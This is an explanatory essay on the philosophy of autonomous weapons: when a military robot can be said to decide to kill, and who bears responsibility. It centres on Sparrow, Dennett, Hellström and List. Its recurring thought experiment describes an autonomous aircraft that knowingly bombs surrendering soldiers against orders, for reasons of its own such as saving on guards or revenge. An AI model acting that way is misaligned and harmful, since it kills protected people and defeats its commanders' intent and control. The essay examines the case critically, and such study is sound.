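# When would a military robot itself have decided to kill?

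## Three ways a robot can be involved in a killing

Armed forces use military robots to scout, to clear mines and, increasingly, to attack. Some armed robots work by remote control. Others are autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. When such a weapon kills someone, people disagree about whether a person killed with an unusually complicated tool or the robot itself decided to kill. The difference matters to armies, to courts and to the relatives of the dead, who may want to know whose decision it was and why it was made.

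The philosopher Robert Sparrow distinguished three scenarios in *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, an interview for Gerhard Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010). Dabringer had asked about Sparrow's comparison of robots with child soldiers, who can decide to kill without being fit to blame for it. Sparrow replied that the comparison concerned only cases where one might plausibly think the robot "itself" had made the decision.

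In the first, the robot is a teleoperated weapon, and a person orders each attack through a remote link. Sparrow's example was the Predator, an American drone whose operators might sit in Nevada while it flew over Afghanistan. The person does the killing, using the robot, and is responsible for it.

In the second, nobody controls the robot while it works. It reacts to circumstances automatically, like clockwork, and Sparrow compares it to a landmine. Nobody thinks a mine is morally responsible for a death, even if we can loosely say that it "chose" to explode at a particular moment. The responsibility belongs to whoever laid it, or whoever ordered or designed it. Sparrow applied the same model to a robot whose very sophisticated computer tracks and attacks various targets, so long as nobody doubts that the machine lacks "consciousness and volition". Computers can make it hard to find out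 which person is responsible, but Sparrow saw nothing new in that, since large organisations and complex systems cause the same difficulty throughout war, and some person is usually still responsible.

The third scenario arises if robots ever act so independently that we become uncomfortable holding people responsible for what the robots do. Sparrow set the threshold where "we want to say that the robot itself made the decision".

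Sparrow added that no military robot of that generation came anywhere near having the capacity for autonomous action that this third scenario requires. Whether robots ever will have it, Sparrow said, depends on the progress of research into genuine artificial intelligence, but he did not predict the outcome. The interview does not define "genuine artificial intelligence", though the contrast with the landmine makes it fairly plain that the phrase means a machine with a mind comparable to ours, as opposed to a very good automatic device. Three years earlier, *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) had used much the same phrase while discussing predictions that machines would become conscious and surpass human abilities before the end of the century.

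The tests for the landmine case and the third scenario can give different results. A robot belongs in the landmine class because of a fact about the robot, its lack of consciousness and volition. It belongs in the third scenario partly because of our reaction, a discomfort and a wish to describe the killing differently. A weapon with no consciousness might behave in ways so hard to follow that its own officers feel uneasy about answering for it. That weapon would be a landmine by the first test and a machine that decides by the second.

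### What "autonomous" can mean

The question is hard partly because writers call nearly everything between a mine and a soldier "autonomous". Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, described the two extremes. In the weakest sense, a weapon is autonomous if it can carry out some significant operation without direct human oversight, and such weapons have been around for a long time. In the strongest sense, it must be a moral agent with free will, responsible for its own actions, and Sparrow thought engineers were still a long way from knowing how to build one.

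Official definitions stay near the weak end. The US Department of Defense's definition, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), covers systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross explains what "select" means in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure properties such as heat, weight, shape or movement, and a match with a general "target profile" triggers the attack. This requires no artificial intelligence, so the committee counts mines as autonomous weapons, though "unsophisticated" ones. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition.

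A mine already qualifies as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC definition, because it fires when something presses hard enough on its sensor and nobody picks the victim. The reason it went off is also easy to explain afterwards. A guided missile is far more complicated, but a person has usually picked its target and its computer only works out how to get there. In 2007 Sparrow wrote that such "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range arms, and the ICRC definition excludes weapons that merely lock on to a target someone has already set. The range from mine to soldier therefore combines two scales, how far people leave the choice of victim open and how much the machine can do. The mine ranks above the missile on the first but far below it on the second. Some missiles are capable machines that also leave the choice of target open. According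 to Sparrow, the American SLAM-ER cruise missile could pick out a target once it had reached its area of operations.

A target-seeking drone goes further still. As with a mine, nobody picks the particular victim in advance, but the drone also carries a computer that has learned to recognise things. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) describes a Russian drone whose operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, its onboard computer picked the exact object to strike, most likely propane tanks. People had chosen the place and the type of target but left the software to choose the specific object.

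The human soldier is at the far end of the range. A soldier also receives orders, but can understand their purpose, refuse them, and be held responsible afterwards for obeying them.

Sparrow's 2016 working definition tries to mark off the middle of this range, where the third scenario might begin. The weapon must be able to identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight, and it must be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. Sparrow added the uncertainty condition to exclude automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. The condition still allows machines whose behaviour we would struggle to explain without the intentional stance, which means treating them as having beliefs, aims and reasons.

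The important word in that definition is "why". It is also uncertain whom a minefield will kill, so uncertainty about the victim cannot distinguish a robot from a mine. Unpredictability in general isn't enough either, because artillery shells go astray and nobody thinks they make decisions. Sparrow recognized this in 2007. One of Sparrow's conditions for a robot's own decision was that the machine act on reasons that respond to its own internal states, which neither a stray shell nor a random number generator could do.

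Armed forces have practical motives for making weapons more autonomous. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each attack, needs a communications link, and an enemy can jam the link or destroy the satellite that carries it. Links also have limited capacity, which caps the number of remotely piloted aircraft in one theatre of war, and a submarine in combat has to keep silent to avoid detection. Air combat may require decisions faster than the human nervous system can manage. Sparrow also listed the cost of operators' training, salaries and medical benefits, and the boredom of long drone flights, which tires pilots and leads to accidents. Once one country fields weapons that don't need a human link, its rivals have a strong incentive to follow. In 2010 Sparrow called the promise that there would always be a human in the loop a "politically expedient fiction". Ukrainian units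 now fly drones that withstand jamming and finish their attacks without an operator, according to Charter 97's *AI Enters The Battlefield In Ukraine* (2026), a summary of reporting by the New York Times. Kramer notes that drone pilots in that war have become prime targets. The United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

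### Causing, deciding, blame and liability

Suppose an autonomous drone strikes a lorry and kills the driver, who turns out to be a civilian. Someone might say that the robot caused the death, decided to kill the driver, is to blame, or is legally liable. People mix up these claims in conversation, and when they argue about killer robots, they often give evidence for one claim and draw conclusions about another.

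The robot is causally responsible for the driver's death, meaning that it brought the death about, but this tells us little because mines and falling rocks can be causally responsible too. Attributing the decision to the robot goes further. It means that the choice between killing and not killing the driver was the robot's, and not merely the effect of a choice some person had made earlier. Deciding to kill is still not the same as being to blame for it, and child soldiers are the standard example of the difference.

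Blame requires moral responsibility, which means being an appropriate target of praise or reproach. In 2007, Sparrow set a very demanding standard for this, arguing that we could hold a machine morally responsible only if it made sense to punish it, and that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer.

Legal liability differs again, because lawmakers can attach it to someone who is not at fault. In 2010 Sparrow expected armed forces to adopt something like "strict liability" for the commander who orders an autonomous weapon into action, who would then answer for any resulting deaths, including ones that no reasonable officer could have foreseen or prevented. Sparrow doubted that this was fair to officers but thought it necessary if armies were to use weapons approaching genuine artificial intelligence, because otherwise probably nobody would answer for the deaths. In the case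 of the lorry, the commander could therefore be liable without having chosen the driver as a target, and perhaps without deserving blame. The ICRC takes the related position that existing law requires humans to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgement because they cannot delegate it to a machine process.

If a robot is to blame for a killing, it presumably decided on it, and if it decided on a killing that took place, it had a part in causing it. But a robot can have a part in causing a killing without deciding on it, and can decide on one without being to blame. Liability doesn't follow from causation, decision or blame, and doesn't imply any of them.

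Even if a robot decided to kill, it does not follow that no human being is responsible, though people often add that step. Sparrow held a version of this view in 2007, claiming that where an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is a substantial moral claim, and armies do not apply it to soldiers, whose decision to shoot is not enough to clear their commander. As Sparrow himself described in 2010, commanders answer for what their troops do, and their responsibility lessens if the troops disobeyed orders and the commander took all feasible steps to stop them.

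### Saying that the robot decided, and being right

Sparrow's phrase "want to say" raises the questions of whether people will say that a robot decided to kill and whether they would be right. Researchers can answer the first with surveys, experiments and records of what soldiers, officials and reporters say after real attacks. This evidence doesn't settle the second, which requires an account of what deciding is and then an examination of whether the weapon does it.

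We say that a mine "chose" its moment without meaning that it decided anything. In Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), Sparrow recalled a promotional article from 2000 about an early guided weapon, titled "This bomb can think before it acts". He remembered wondering in what sense this was true, and whether it could be. Descriptions of the drone at the petrol station differed in a similar way. A Ukrainian air defence commander told Kramer that machines were "making decisions to strike", while a Ukrainian drone expert called the weapon "a preprogrammed tool", though the two could have agreed about everything the drone did.

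How people describe a military technology also depends on what they want. In the 2016 interview, Sparrow observed that the same people may call a technology radically new when they want attention or funding, then insist that armies have been doing this for years when they want to reassure everyone. The claim of novelty weakens the natural defence of an autonomous weapon, which is that it is only a tool an officer uses to kill. That defence is a serious one, because an officer who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates a thousand kilometres away seldom knows who will die, and we still say that the officer killed them. But Sparrow remarked that the more advocates praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions without human input, the harder it becomes to see it as just a means of carrying out someone's intention.

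Ordinary speech still has some value as evidence. When philosophers write that "we want to say" something, they usually mean that a competent speaker who knew the facts would be inclined to say it, and they treat that inclination as evidence about the concept. The judgements of people who know how a weapon works therefore carry some weight, and much more than a poll of people who have only heard that it uses AI.

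Sparrow's claim about the robots of 2010 concerned their capacities. If a survey that year had found that most people credited the Predator with decisions to kill, it would have shown that most people were wrong about the Predator, without refuting the claim. To refute it, someone would have had to examine the machines, and to know what to look for, they would have needed an account of what makes a decision the robot's own.

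## Philosophical accounts of when a decision is the robot's own

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* describes a bombing that any account of robot decisions should be able to handle. An autonomous aircraft, directed by sophisticated artificial intelligence, bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signaled their surrender. The laws of war forbid attacking such soldiers, who are hors de combat (out of the fight), and a human pilot who did so would face a war crimes charge. The aircraft knows the situation and what its bombs will do, and it has neither made a targeting error nor misread its orders. It also has a reason for the attack. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may have wanted to frighten enemy troops who were watching, test its weapons, or avenge robots that the enemy had just destroyed.

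Sparrow's story makes it hard to deny that the aircraft decided to kill, partly because he uses words like "deliberately" and "revenge", which already imply that the aircraft has some kind of mind. Philosophers disagree about what would have to be true of a machine for such words to apply to it literally, and a few think they never could.

### Reasons of its own

Sparrow's 2007 condition concerns where a robot's reasons come from. It requires the robot to act on reasons that respond to its own internal states, which Sparrow called its "desires", "beliefs" and "values" (the quotation marks are Sparrow's). Sparrow expected the robot to form and revise its beliefs as it learned from experience.

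This view is appealing because it fits how we would explain the soldiers' deaths. If a mine had killed them, we would trace their deaths through its mechanism to the person who laid it. But a machine that has learned from its surroundings may make choices that reflect what it has learned more than what its programmers wrote, so a good part of the explanation would lie in the machine itself. Sparrow compared the programmers to parents, whom we don't hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

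Unpredictability alone could not take the place of such reasons. Buyers expect "smart" weapons to hit the right target more often than "dumb" ones, so it would be odd if being less sure what a weapon would hit made it autonomous. One of Sparrow's child soldiers, sent as an assassin, might be more certain to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, even though only the child could choose not to kill.

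The aircraft meets this condition because Sparrow stipulated that it does. It is less clear that its reasons are its own. In an endnote, Sparrow remarked that armed forces might well program such weapons to preserve friendly forces, attack enemy morale and gather information about new bombs. An aircraft that kills prisoners to save on guards would then be pursuing the air force's aim by a method the air force forbids. Yet in the same paper Sparrow contrasts autonomous agents, whose actions reflect their own ends, with agents whose actions are determined by the ends of others. By that standard, most of the aircraft's possible motives come from the air force. Revenge looks more like its own, though even that might come from an instruction to take account of friendly casualties.

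Humans face this difficulty too. A soldier gets the aim of winning from the army and a fear of pain from nature. If a reason were a person's own only when they had chosen the end it serves, and had chosen that end for a further reason of their own, nobody would have any reasons of their own. A defender of Sparrow's condition therefore needs a weaker requirement, such as the ability to question an end and drop it. Sparrow wrote that a fully autonomous agent has chosen its ends "in some sense", but did not specify the sense because that would have meant settling the problem of free will.

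The same endnote raises a second problem. The aircraft need not contain anything that corresponds to "revenge" or "the cost of guards". It might only run an algorithm that weighs battlefield factors, and an observer would infer a reason from the result. The condition appeared to concern what happens inside the machine, but for this example Sparrow accepted the observer's interpretation instead, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett for the method.

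### Reasons that an observer supplies

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) explained the method with a chess computer. An opponent could try to predict its next move in three ways. An opponent who takes the physical stance uses the laws of nature to trace the electrical signals through the circuits. One who takes the design stance follows the program, assuming that every part works as intended. One who takes the intentional stance asks what the most rational move would be for something that wants to win and has the information this computer has.

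Dennett wrote that by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. He thought an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine much like an intelligent human player. We do the same with animals. If a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without studying its brain.

Dennett defined an "intentional system" as a thing whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not conclude that the chess computer really had beliefs. Taking the intentional stance is a practical choice, and people can change stances as their purpose changes. The computer's opponent treats it as a player, a programmer who wants to improve it examines its design, and a repairman looks at its wiring.

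Sparrow's 2016 working definition relies on the intentional stance to distinguish autonomous weapons from automatic ones. Sparrow thought the clearest case was a weapon whose behaviour depends mainly on machine learning or on genetic algorithms, which are programs that improve by variation and selection. The surrender aircraft easily qualifies, since Sparrow had already described its motives from the intentional stance.

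The need for the intentional stance would be a very lenient test of whether a machine has decided something. Chess programs would have passed it decades ago. The test also makes the answer depend on who is asking. The soldiers on the road can only guess at what the aircraft wants, while an engineer with its logs and source code might work through the bombing line by line and never mention a motive. It would be strange if the aircraft had decided to kill from the soldiers' point of view but not from the engineer's, and stranger still if a better debugging tool could mean that last year's decisions no longer counted as decisions.

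A machine's behavior can also be opaque without anything resembling a reason behind it. If a camera program mistakes a school bus for a tank because of shadows, we may be unable to explain the mistake, and it won't help to ask what a rational agent would have wanted. Dennett's stance works only where we can assume the machine is well designed for its goals.

Dennett's later work contains a better argument for crediting machines with decisions. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett 2020, first published in the 1990s) discusses the computer that kills most of its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It compares this computer with a real one, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. Deep Blue took a stray pawn while its own king was under heavy attack, because it had calculated, as nobody else had, that there was time to do so.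 Its designers did not find the winning moves and would not have dared to play some of them. Dennett argued that we can congratulate the designers on their machine, but only as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers when Kasparov wins.

This reasoning relies on who worked out what to do in the game. Suppose no programmer or officer had ever thought of bombing prisoners, and the aircraft arrived at the option by itself. Then there would be a definite basis for saying that the killing was the aircraft's idea. But that may not be enough to make the decision its own. A navigation app finds routes that nobody planned, and we don't say that it decided where to go. Deep Blue likewise found its own way to a victory that other people wanted. Whether the aircraft chose a goal or only a means again depends on whose ends it had, since killing the prisoners could have been its own aim or a step towards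 somebody else's.

Dennett's essay also offers a way to separate reasons that guide a machine from reasons we read into it. In asking whether HAL might have been brainwashed, Dennett wrote that to think for ourselves we must be capable of being "moved by reasons", so that new evidence and further considerations can change what we do. Investigators could test the aircraft for this in a simulator by replaying the surrender and telling it that a friendly unit with room for prisoners is a kilometre away. If it had attacked to avoid using guards, it should now hold its fire. If it bombs the column anyway, we had only read that reason into its behaviour. Holding its fire would show that the reason we gave had influenced its decision, but not that the aircraft felt anything or had chosen its own ends.

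Dennett thought blame required more than this. A morally responsible agent must have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, and Deep Blue showed little sign of any. David C. Wilson, discussing Dennett's earlier work, pointed out that to be consistent, Dennett must ascribe these higher-order states on the same practical grounds as simple ones. Higher-order states therefore make the machine more complicated, but they bring us no closer to a fact about it that holds whether or not describing it that way is useful.

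### How much the robot does alone

Perhaps we shouldn't look for a threshold at which a decision becomes the robot's own. The computer scientist Thomas Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012), started from the fact that ordinary definitions of autonomy cover almost anything. One standard definition includes any system that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and the researchers who proposed it admitted that a thermostat qualifies. A landmine qualifies too, though it has only one sensor, one possible action and one decision rule.

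Hellström therefore proposed to measure "autonomous power", meaning the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that an agent can perform on its own. A crossbow has slightly more than none, since the bolt travels to the target by itself. A cruise missile that steers by comparing the terrain with stored maps has much more. Hellström ranked the Phalanx higher still, along with the SGR-1, a stationary sentry robot that Samsung built for the Korean border and that can be set to fire without an operator. The robots in science fiction films have almost as much autonomous power as humans.

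Hellström's main claim is that the more autonomous power a robot has, the more we will tend to hold it morally responsible. The chain of command gives this some support, since a general whose orders leave a lot open bears more responsibility than a private who must do exactly as told. If soldiers begin to tell robots to "secure that hill" and leave them to work out what that involves, we may start to think of robots in the same way. The surrender aircraft has a great deal of autonomous power, so Hellström would expect many people to hold it partly responsible. He added that our tendency to hold robots responsible would not justify doing so, and that designers might want to discourage it.

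Even as a description, the scale is a weak guide to killing because it adds up everything a machine does. An aircraft that could take off, cross an ocean, evade missiles and land without help would have enormous autonomous power, but if it bombed only the coordinates an officer had typed in, it would have no control over whom it killed. A crude sentry gun might have full control over that choice. To attribute a particular killing to a machine, we need to know how much power it had over the choice to kill, and its navigation skill is irrelevant. The Phalanx shows the difference. Hellström ranked it among the more autonomous weapons in service because it detects, evaluates and engages targets unaided, while Sparrow excluded it from the autonomous class because nobody has to wonder about its motives.

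The definition also depends on the phrase "on its own", which Hellström left vague on purpose. Someone who thinks the aircraft merely carries out its makers' instructions will deny that it does anything on its own, however many things it does.

### Agents without minds

Some philosophers think robots could be agents in much the same way as organisations, which make decisions without having a mind in any ordinary sense. A bank refuses a loan and a court rejects an appeal, but we don't suppose that either feels anything.

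Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that an agent must respond to a stimulus by changing its state, be able to change its state without a stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which it changes. It does not need free will, feelings or mental states. They call any agent whose actions can do good or evil a "moral agent", a term most philosophers reserve for a being that can understand moral reasons, act on them and answer for what it does. They separate moral agency from responsibility. An agent counts as evil if any of its actions crosses a moral threshold that people have defined, so the surrender aircraft could be an evil agent without being responsible for what it did.

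The three requirements apply only relative to a "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features we have chosen to observe. An ordinary mine responds to a footstep but does nothing without one. A mine with a timer that disarms it after a month also changes state unprompted, but it still can't change its own rules. Whether a drone with trained recognition software can change its rules depends on the period we observe. Its rules are fixed during a single flight, but they have changed thousands of times if we include its training. Floridi and Sanders can accept both descriptions, which is an advantage for many purposes in computer ethics. It is a disadvantage if we want to know whether the drone decided something, because we could get either answer by choosing the period.

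The philosopher Philip Brey (2014) suggested the more modest term "moral factors" for artefacts that influence moral outcomes. These artefacts are components of a larger arrangement of people and things, and we can study their effects without calling them agents. Brey's vocabulary seems sufficient to describe the behaviour of a mine or a simple drone.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) developed the comparison with organisations further. For List, an intentional agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on the second in light of the first. A company can meet these conditions. Economists explain a firm's prices, and political scientists explain a state's foreign policy, by treating the firm or state as pursuing goals, and List argued that they couldn't explain these things properly otherwise. He held that if we can't explain an entity's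 behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has that property. He therefore took the need to ascribe agency as evidence that the agency is real, whereas Dennett in 1971 had said only that treating the chess computer as a player worked.

The surrender aircraft is an intentional agent on List's definition because it represents the soldiers as having surrendered, has goals, and acts on both. It might still not be a moral agent, which List treats as a more demanding status, and he allowed that some weaker systems are best seen as "advanced tools". But he counted military systems that make high-stakes choices by themselves among the first artefacts to be "genuine decision-makers". The stakes seem irrelevant to whether a system is a decision-maker, since a mine's behaviour is also a matter of life and death and this doesn't make the mine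 any more of an agent.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argued that corporate moral responsibility is the wrong model for machines. They held that corporations and AI agents differ in ways that matter both to the moral arguments for holding corporations responsible and to the metaphysical arguments about what kind of thing a corporation is. Their argument was about responsibility, but one difference also matters for decisions. When a bank refuses a loan, the bank as a whole need not be conscious, but somebody there usually understands what a loan is and what the refusal will mean, or wrote the policy with that understanding. Between its launch and the bombing, the surrender aircraft may contain no one who understands anything. The example of companies therefore can't show that a decision is possible without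 any minds, even though it shows that a decision-maker doesn't need a single mind of its own.

### Consciousness and will

On another view, a machine without this understanding can't decide anything, because deciding requires consciousness and volition, which Sparrow's landmine class lacks. If so, the aircraft decided to kill the prisoners only if it was aware of them and willed their deaths, and the statement that it acted "with full knowledge" was a figure of speech.

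A sleepwalker can open doors, avoid furniture and attack someone, all in a way that looks purposeful. If one killed a person, we would probably say that they never decided to. Since the sleepwalker's behaviour may be far more complex than a drone's, complexity and apparent purpose don't seem to be enough for a decision. Deciding to kill, as opposed to deciding to release a bomb, may also require some grasp of what a death is. A machine that has only handled categories and coordinates might not have this, however accurately it forecasts casualties.

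But we may deny that sleepwalkers decide to attack because they don't respond to reasons, rather than because they lack consciousness. We can't talk a sleepwalker out of an attack by pointing out that the victim is a friend. If so, a machine that did respond to such reasons would have a stronger claim to have decided than the sleepwalker, even if it felt nothing. Criminal law gives this reply some support. Dennett noted that the legal idea of a guilty mind requires states such as purpose and belief but no remorse or other emotion, and that being cold-blooded doesn't lessen a murderer's guilt. He thought many computer programs already had rudimentary purposes and beliefs. But cold-blooded murderers are conscious, so the point about emotion doesn't show that consciousness is unnecessary.

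"Volition" raises other problems. In 2007 Sparrow said that an autonomous machine's orders influence its actions without determining them, so that it "could" attack a different target, but he admitted that the meaning of this "could" was somewhat mysterious. A computer given the same inputs in the same state will normally do the same thing. If that rules out volition in computers, it may rule it out in people too, since philosophers have not agreed on whether human brains are any different. If it doesn't, we need some other way to tell which machines have volition.

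Requiring consciousness also makes the question hard to investigate, because investigators could inspect all of the aircraft's code and logs and still disagree about whether it was conscious. That doesn't make the requirement wrong, since some truths are hard to discover. But anyone who adopts it should be cautious about saying that a given robot certainly did decide, and somewhat cautious about saying that a very advanced one certainly did not. Sparrow's wording allows for this caution. His landmine model holds only while there is no question that the machine lacks a mind, so serious doubt on that point would undermine it.

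### The robot as a tool

The most sceptical position is that a robot's decisions will never be its own, however advanced it becomes, because it will always be a tool. Hellström cites the philosopher Deborah Johnson as claiming that machines do not and never will have mental states such as intention, and that robots therefore cannot properly be held morally responsible. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reaches a similar conclusion on more practical grounds. Because people build and own robots, and either set the robots' goals or choose how the robots will acquire them, she urges us to keep treating robots as instruments and ourselves as the ones who act.

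On this view the air force killed the prisoners, using an aircraft. This description is attractive for most real weapons, and it keeps attention on people who can change what they do. In Sparrow's story, though, the officer ordered an attack on enemy forces and the programmers wanted an efficient aircraft, and none of them intended to kill prisoners. A tool normally carries out somebody's intention, but this killing was done for a reason that no person had. The tool theorist can reply that badly designed tools often kill people. When a car's brakes fail and a pedestrian dies, nobody decided on the death, and we don't need to find a decision in the car. The reply is good, but it changes the position. The tool theorist is now calling the killing an accident that nobody decided on, rather than a human decision carried out by machine.

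Sparrow wrote in 2016 that when an autonomous weapon attacks, we might say there is in some fundamental sense "no one who decides" whether the target should live or die. Not every death in war needs to have a decision behind it, so the fact that no human decided to kill doesn't show that the robot did, though people often assume it does.

*The "Bright Green Line" of Responsibility*, a short paper on robot weapons, presents a thought experiment in which police teams receive "smart" rifles that will not fire at unarmed people. At first the number of hostages shot by police drops sharply, but then the most successful officers discover that they do best if they "shoot everything that moves and let the gun sort it out". In the story, the rifle's error rate would have to rise more than tenfold before another strategy gave better results. By then the rifle determines who lives and who dies because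 the officers have stopped choosing, even though its software is no more intelligent than when it arrived. The paper distinguishes this "operational" autonomy from the autonomy of something with goals of its own. The rifle has only operational autonomy, but it would still be odd to say that the officers pick their victims.

None of this shows that machines could decide, but Dennett's essay on HAL contains an argument against the claim that they never could. Whatever a computer-based mind gains from a lifetime of learning is a very long string of bits, which programmers could in principle write by hand. The resulting machine would have exactly the same abilities and dispositions as the one that had learned them, so Dennett concluded that it should have the same moral standing. If he is right, having been made by people for a purpose can't by itself stop something from deciding. Johnson would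 have to show that no program could amount to an intention, which is a claim about minds and needs support from a theory of mind. The argument doesn't refute Bryson's position, because that position is advice on how to treat the machines we build. For the same reason, her position doesn't tell us whether a machine we had unwisely built had made a decision.

### A simpler drone on the same road

Suppose the officer had sent a cheap drone instead. Engineers have trained its camera software to recognise military lorries, and the drone dives at the nearest match. The soldiers are standing beside their lorry with their hands up. The drone hits the lorry and kills them, and so they die as they did in Sparrow's story.

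| Account | Aircraft that knowingly bombs the soldiers | Drone that hits the nearest lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasons (Sparrow, 2007) | Yes, if its ends are really its own | No. It applies a rule and has no ends of its own |
| Need for the intentional stance (Sparrow, 2016) | Yes | Doubtful. The rule explains most strikes, but a mistaken match may be hard to explain |
| Autonomous power (Hellström) | High, so people will tend to hold it responsible | Modest, so fewer people will |
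| Agency without mental states (Floridi and Sanders) | Yes, since it learns | Depends on whether we count its training |
| Intentional agency (List) | Yes | At most a very simple agent, perhaps an advanced tool |
| Consciousness and volition | Only if it has both | No |
| Tool view | No | No |

None of these accounts clearly implies that the drone decided. Those that come closest set very weak conditions for deciding, so a person who relied on them to say that the drone "decided" would be claiming much less than most listeners would assume. The accounts are more evenly divided on the aircraft, and they disagree mainly about minds. Someone who doubts that an unconscious machine can have reasons will reject the conclusion that the aircraft decided, and learning more about its behaviour may not change their view.

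The relatives' question of why these soldiers died also has a different answer for each weapon. For the aircraft, a true answer would mention the surrender, because the aircraft represented it and took it into account. The drone cannot represent a surrender. It killed these soldiers because their lorry was the nearest, and it would have attacked the lorry even if they had been fighting or the lorry had been empty. Deciding to kill prisoners surely requires that the fact that they are prisoners, or at least that they are people, could have made a difference.

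The table treats the need for the intentional stance as a test of deciding, which is slightly unfair to Sparrow's 2016 paper. Sparrow proposed this criterion to pick out an interesting class of weapons, and did not claim that every weapon in the class makes decisions in the full sense. Weapons that use machine learning are central examples of the class, so even the lorry-hunting drone might belong to it.

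### Sparrow's changing threshold

Sparrow therefore draws the line in different places in different texts. In 2007, Sparrow described a wide region between machines that merely cause things and full moral agents, and placed child soldiers in it. To enter this region, a machine needed enough complexity, and internal states that function as ends, so that we could no longer attribute its actions to the people who set it in motion. Sparrow required it to be a fit object of punishment only at the top of the region. Robots of the time fell well short of the region, but Sparrow found it easy to imagine them entering it.

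In the 2010 interview, Sparrow keeps the same category and describes its members as creatures that are the origin of their actions without being responsible for them. But he now requires a machine to have "genuine artificial intelligence" to belong to it. In 2007, a machine with goals and the ability to learn might have qualified whether or not it was conscious. Under the 2010 wording, that machine would remain a kind of landmine unless there was a real question about whether it had a mind.

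In 2016 Sparrow lowered his threshold for calling a weapon autonomous but raised his threshold for saying that the robot itself kills. He wrote that treating the robot as the killer "seems problematic" unless it is actually a moral agent, which is more than he had required of the child soldiers. He also conceded that his 2007 argument about responsibility probably needs a richer idea of autonomy than his 2016 working definition, and that some weapons then under development would have no agency at all. He still saw some appeal in the other view, because a machine might have enough agency, "or a simulacrum of such", to interfere with the commander's intention without being a moral agent.

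The papers need not contradict each other, because they had different purposes, and a definition meant for a debate about banning weapons should cover weapons that somebody might soon build. But readers who assume the papers share one definition can badly misjudge how far off Sparrow's third scenario is. Under the 2016 definition, a weapon with a learned targeting program may already be autonomous. The middle region described in 2007 requires the machine to have ends of its own, and people can look for evidence of those by varying the facts and seeing what the machine does. The 2010 threshold requires machines with minds like ours, for which there is no agreed test. A drone that uses machine learning may therefore meet Sparrow's 2016 definition of an autonomous weapon, but its use of machine learning gives us no reason to say that it decides to kill.

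## Arguments about whether a robot that decides can be held responsible

Suppose the aircraft that bombed the surrendering soldiers made the decision itself. A human pilot who did the same would stand trial, but here it is hard to know whom to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who was thinking of machines that learn, gave the name "responsibility gap" to cases where a machine causes a wrongful harm and we cannot fairly blame any person or machine for it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his explanation that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he thought society would have to choose between banning such machines and living with the gap.

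In 2007, Sparrow gave a narrower version of the argument. He considered only weapons that act for reasons of their own, and concluded that sending them to war would be wrong.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow starts from the rule that an army fighting justly may kill only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, especially those of civilians. The rule is partly about respect, because an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it was done. It also has a practical purpose, since courts can't prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the criminal. Sparrow accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for an accident in war, so using a weapon breaks the rule only if we typically can't hold anyone responsible for the people it kills.

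Sparrow thinks it would be fair to blame the programmers only if they had been negligent, even though the aircraft was presumably not supposed to bomb prisoners. They may not have been negligent if they warned the air force that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the air force took over the responsibility by using it anyway. More importantly, the more a machine learns for itself, the less its programmers control what it does.

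Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. Sparrow agrees that this would be fair if the robot were merely unpredictable, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage likewise accepts the risk of stray shells. But if the robot really chooses its own targets, at some point we would be punishing the officer for a decision the officer did not control.

That leaves the machine, which Sparrow would hold responsible only if it made sense to punish it. We must be able to imagine punishing a wrongdoer, even if we can't do it in practice, as when a murderer escapes. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up, sending shocks through its damage sensors, or destroying it. None of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered and its suffering moved us as a person's does. A grieving relative who asked whether the robot had suffered enough would not be satisfied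 to hear that its gears needed oil or that it missed playing chess online. And if we learned later that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot we punished and owed it compensation.

Sparrow concludes that nobody may be responsible for the soldiers' deaths. The air force can still hold the officer responsible, but it then risks doing the officer a grave injustice. Using the weapon is therefore unfair either to the people it kills or to the person who sent it.

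Two of Sparrow's endnotes show where this argument is vulnerable. In one, he says it is an oversimplification to claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does, because others may share responsibility for the circumstances in which it acts or for helping it. In the other, he admits that punishment might not need to involve suffering if it is meant to reform the offender. Most of the replies to Sparrow build on one of these admissions.

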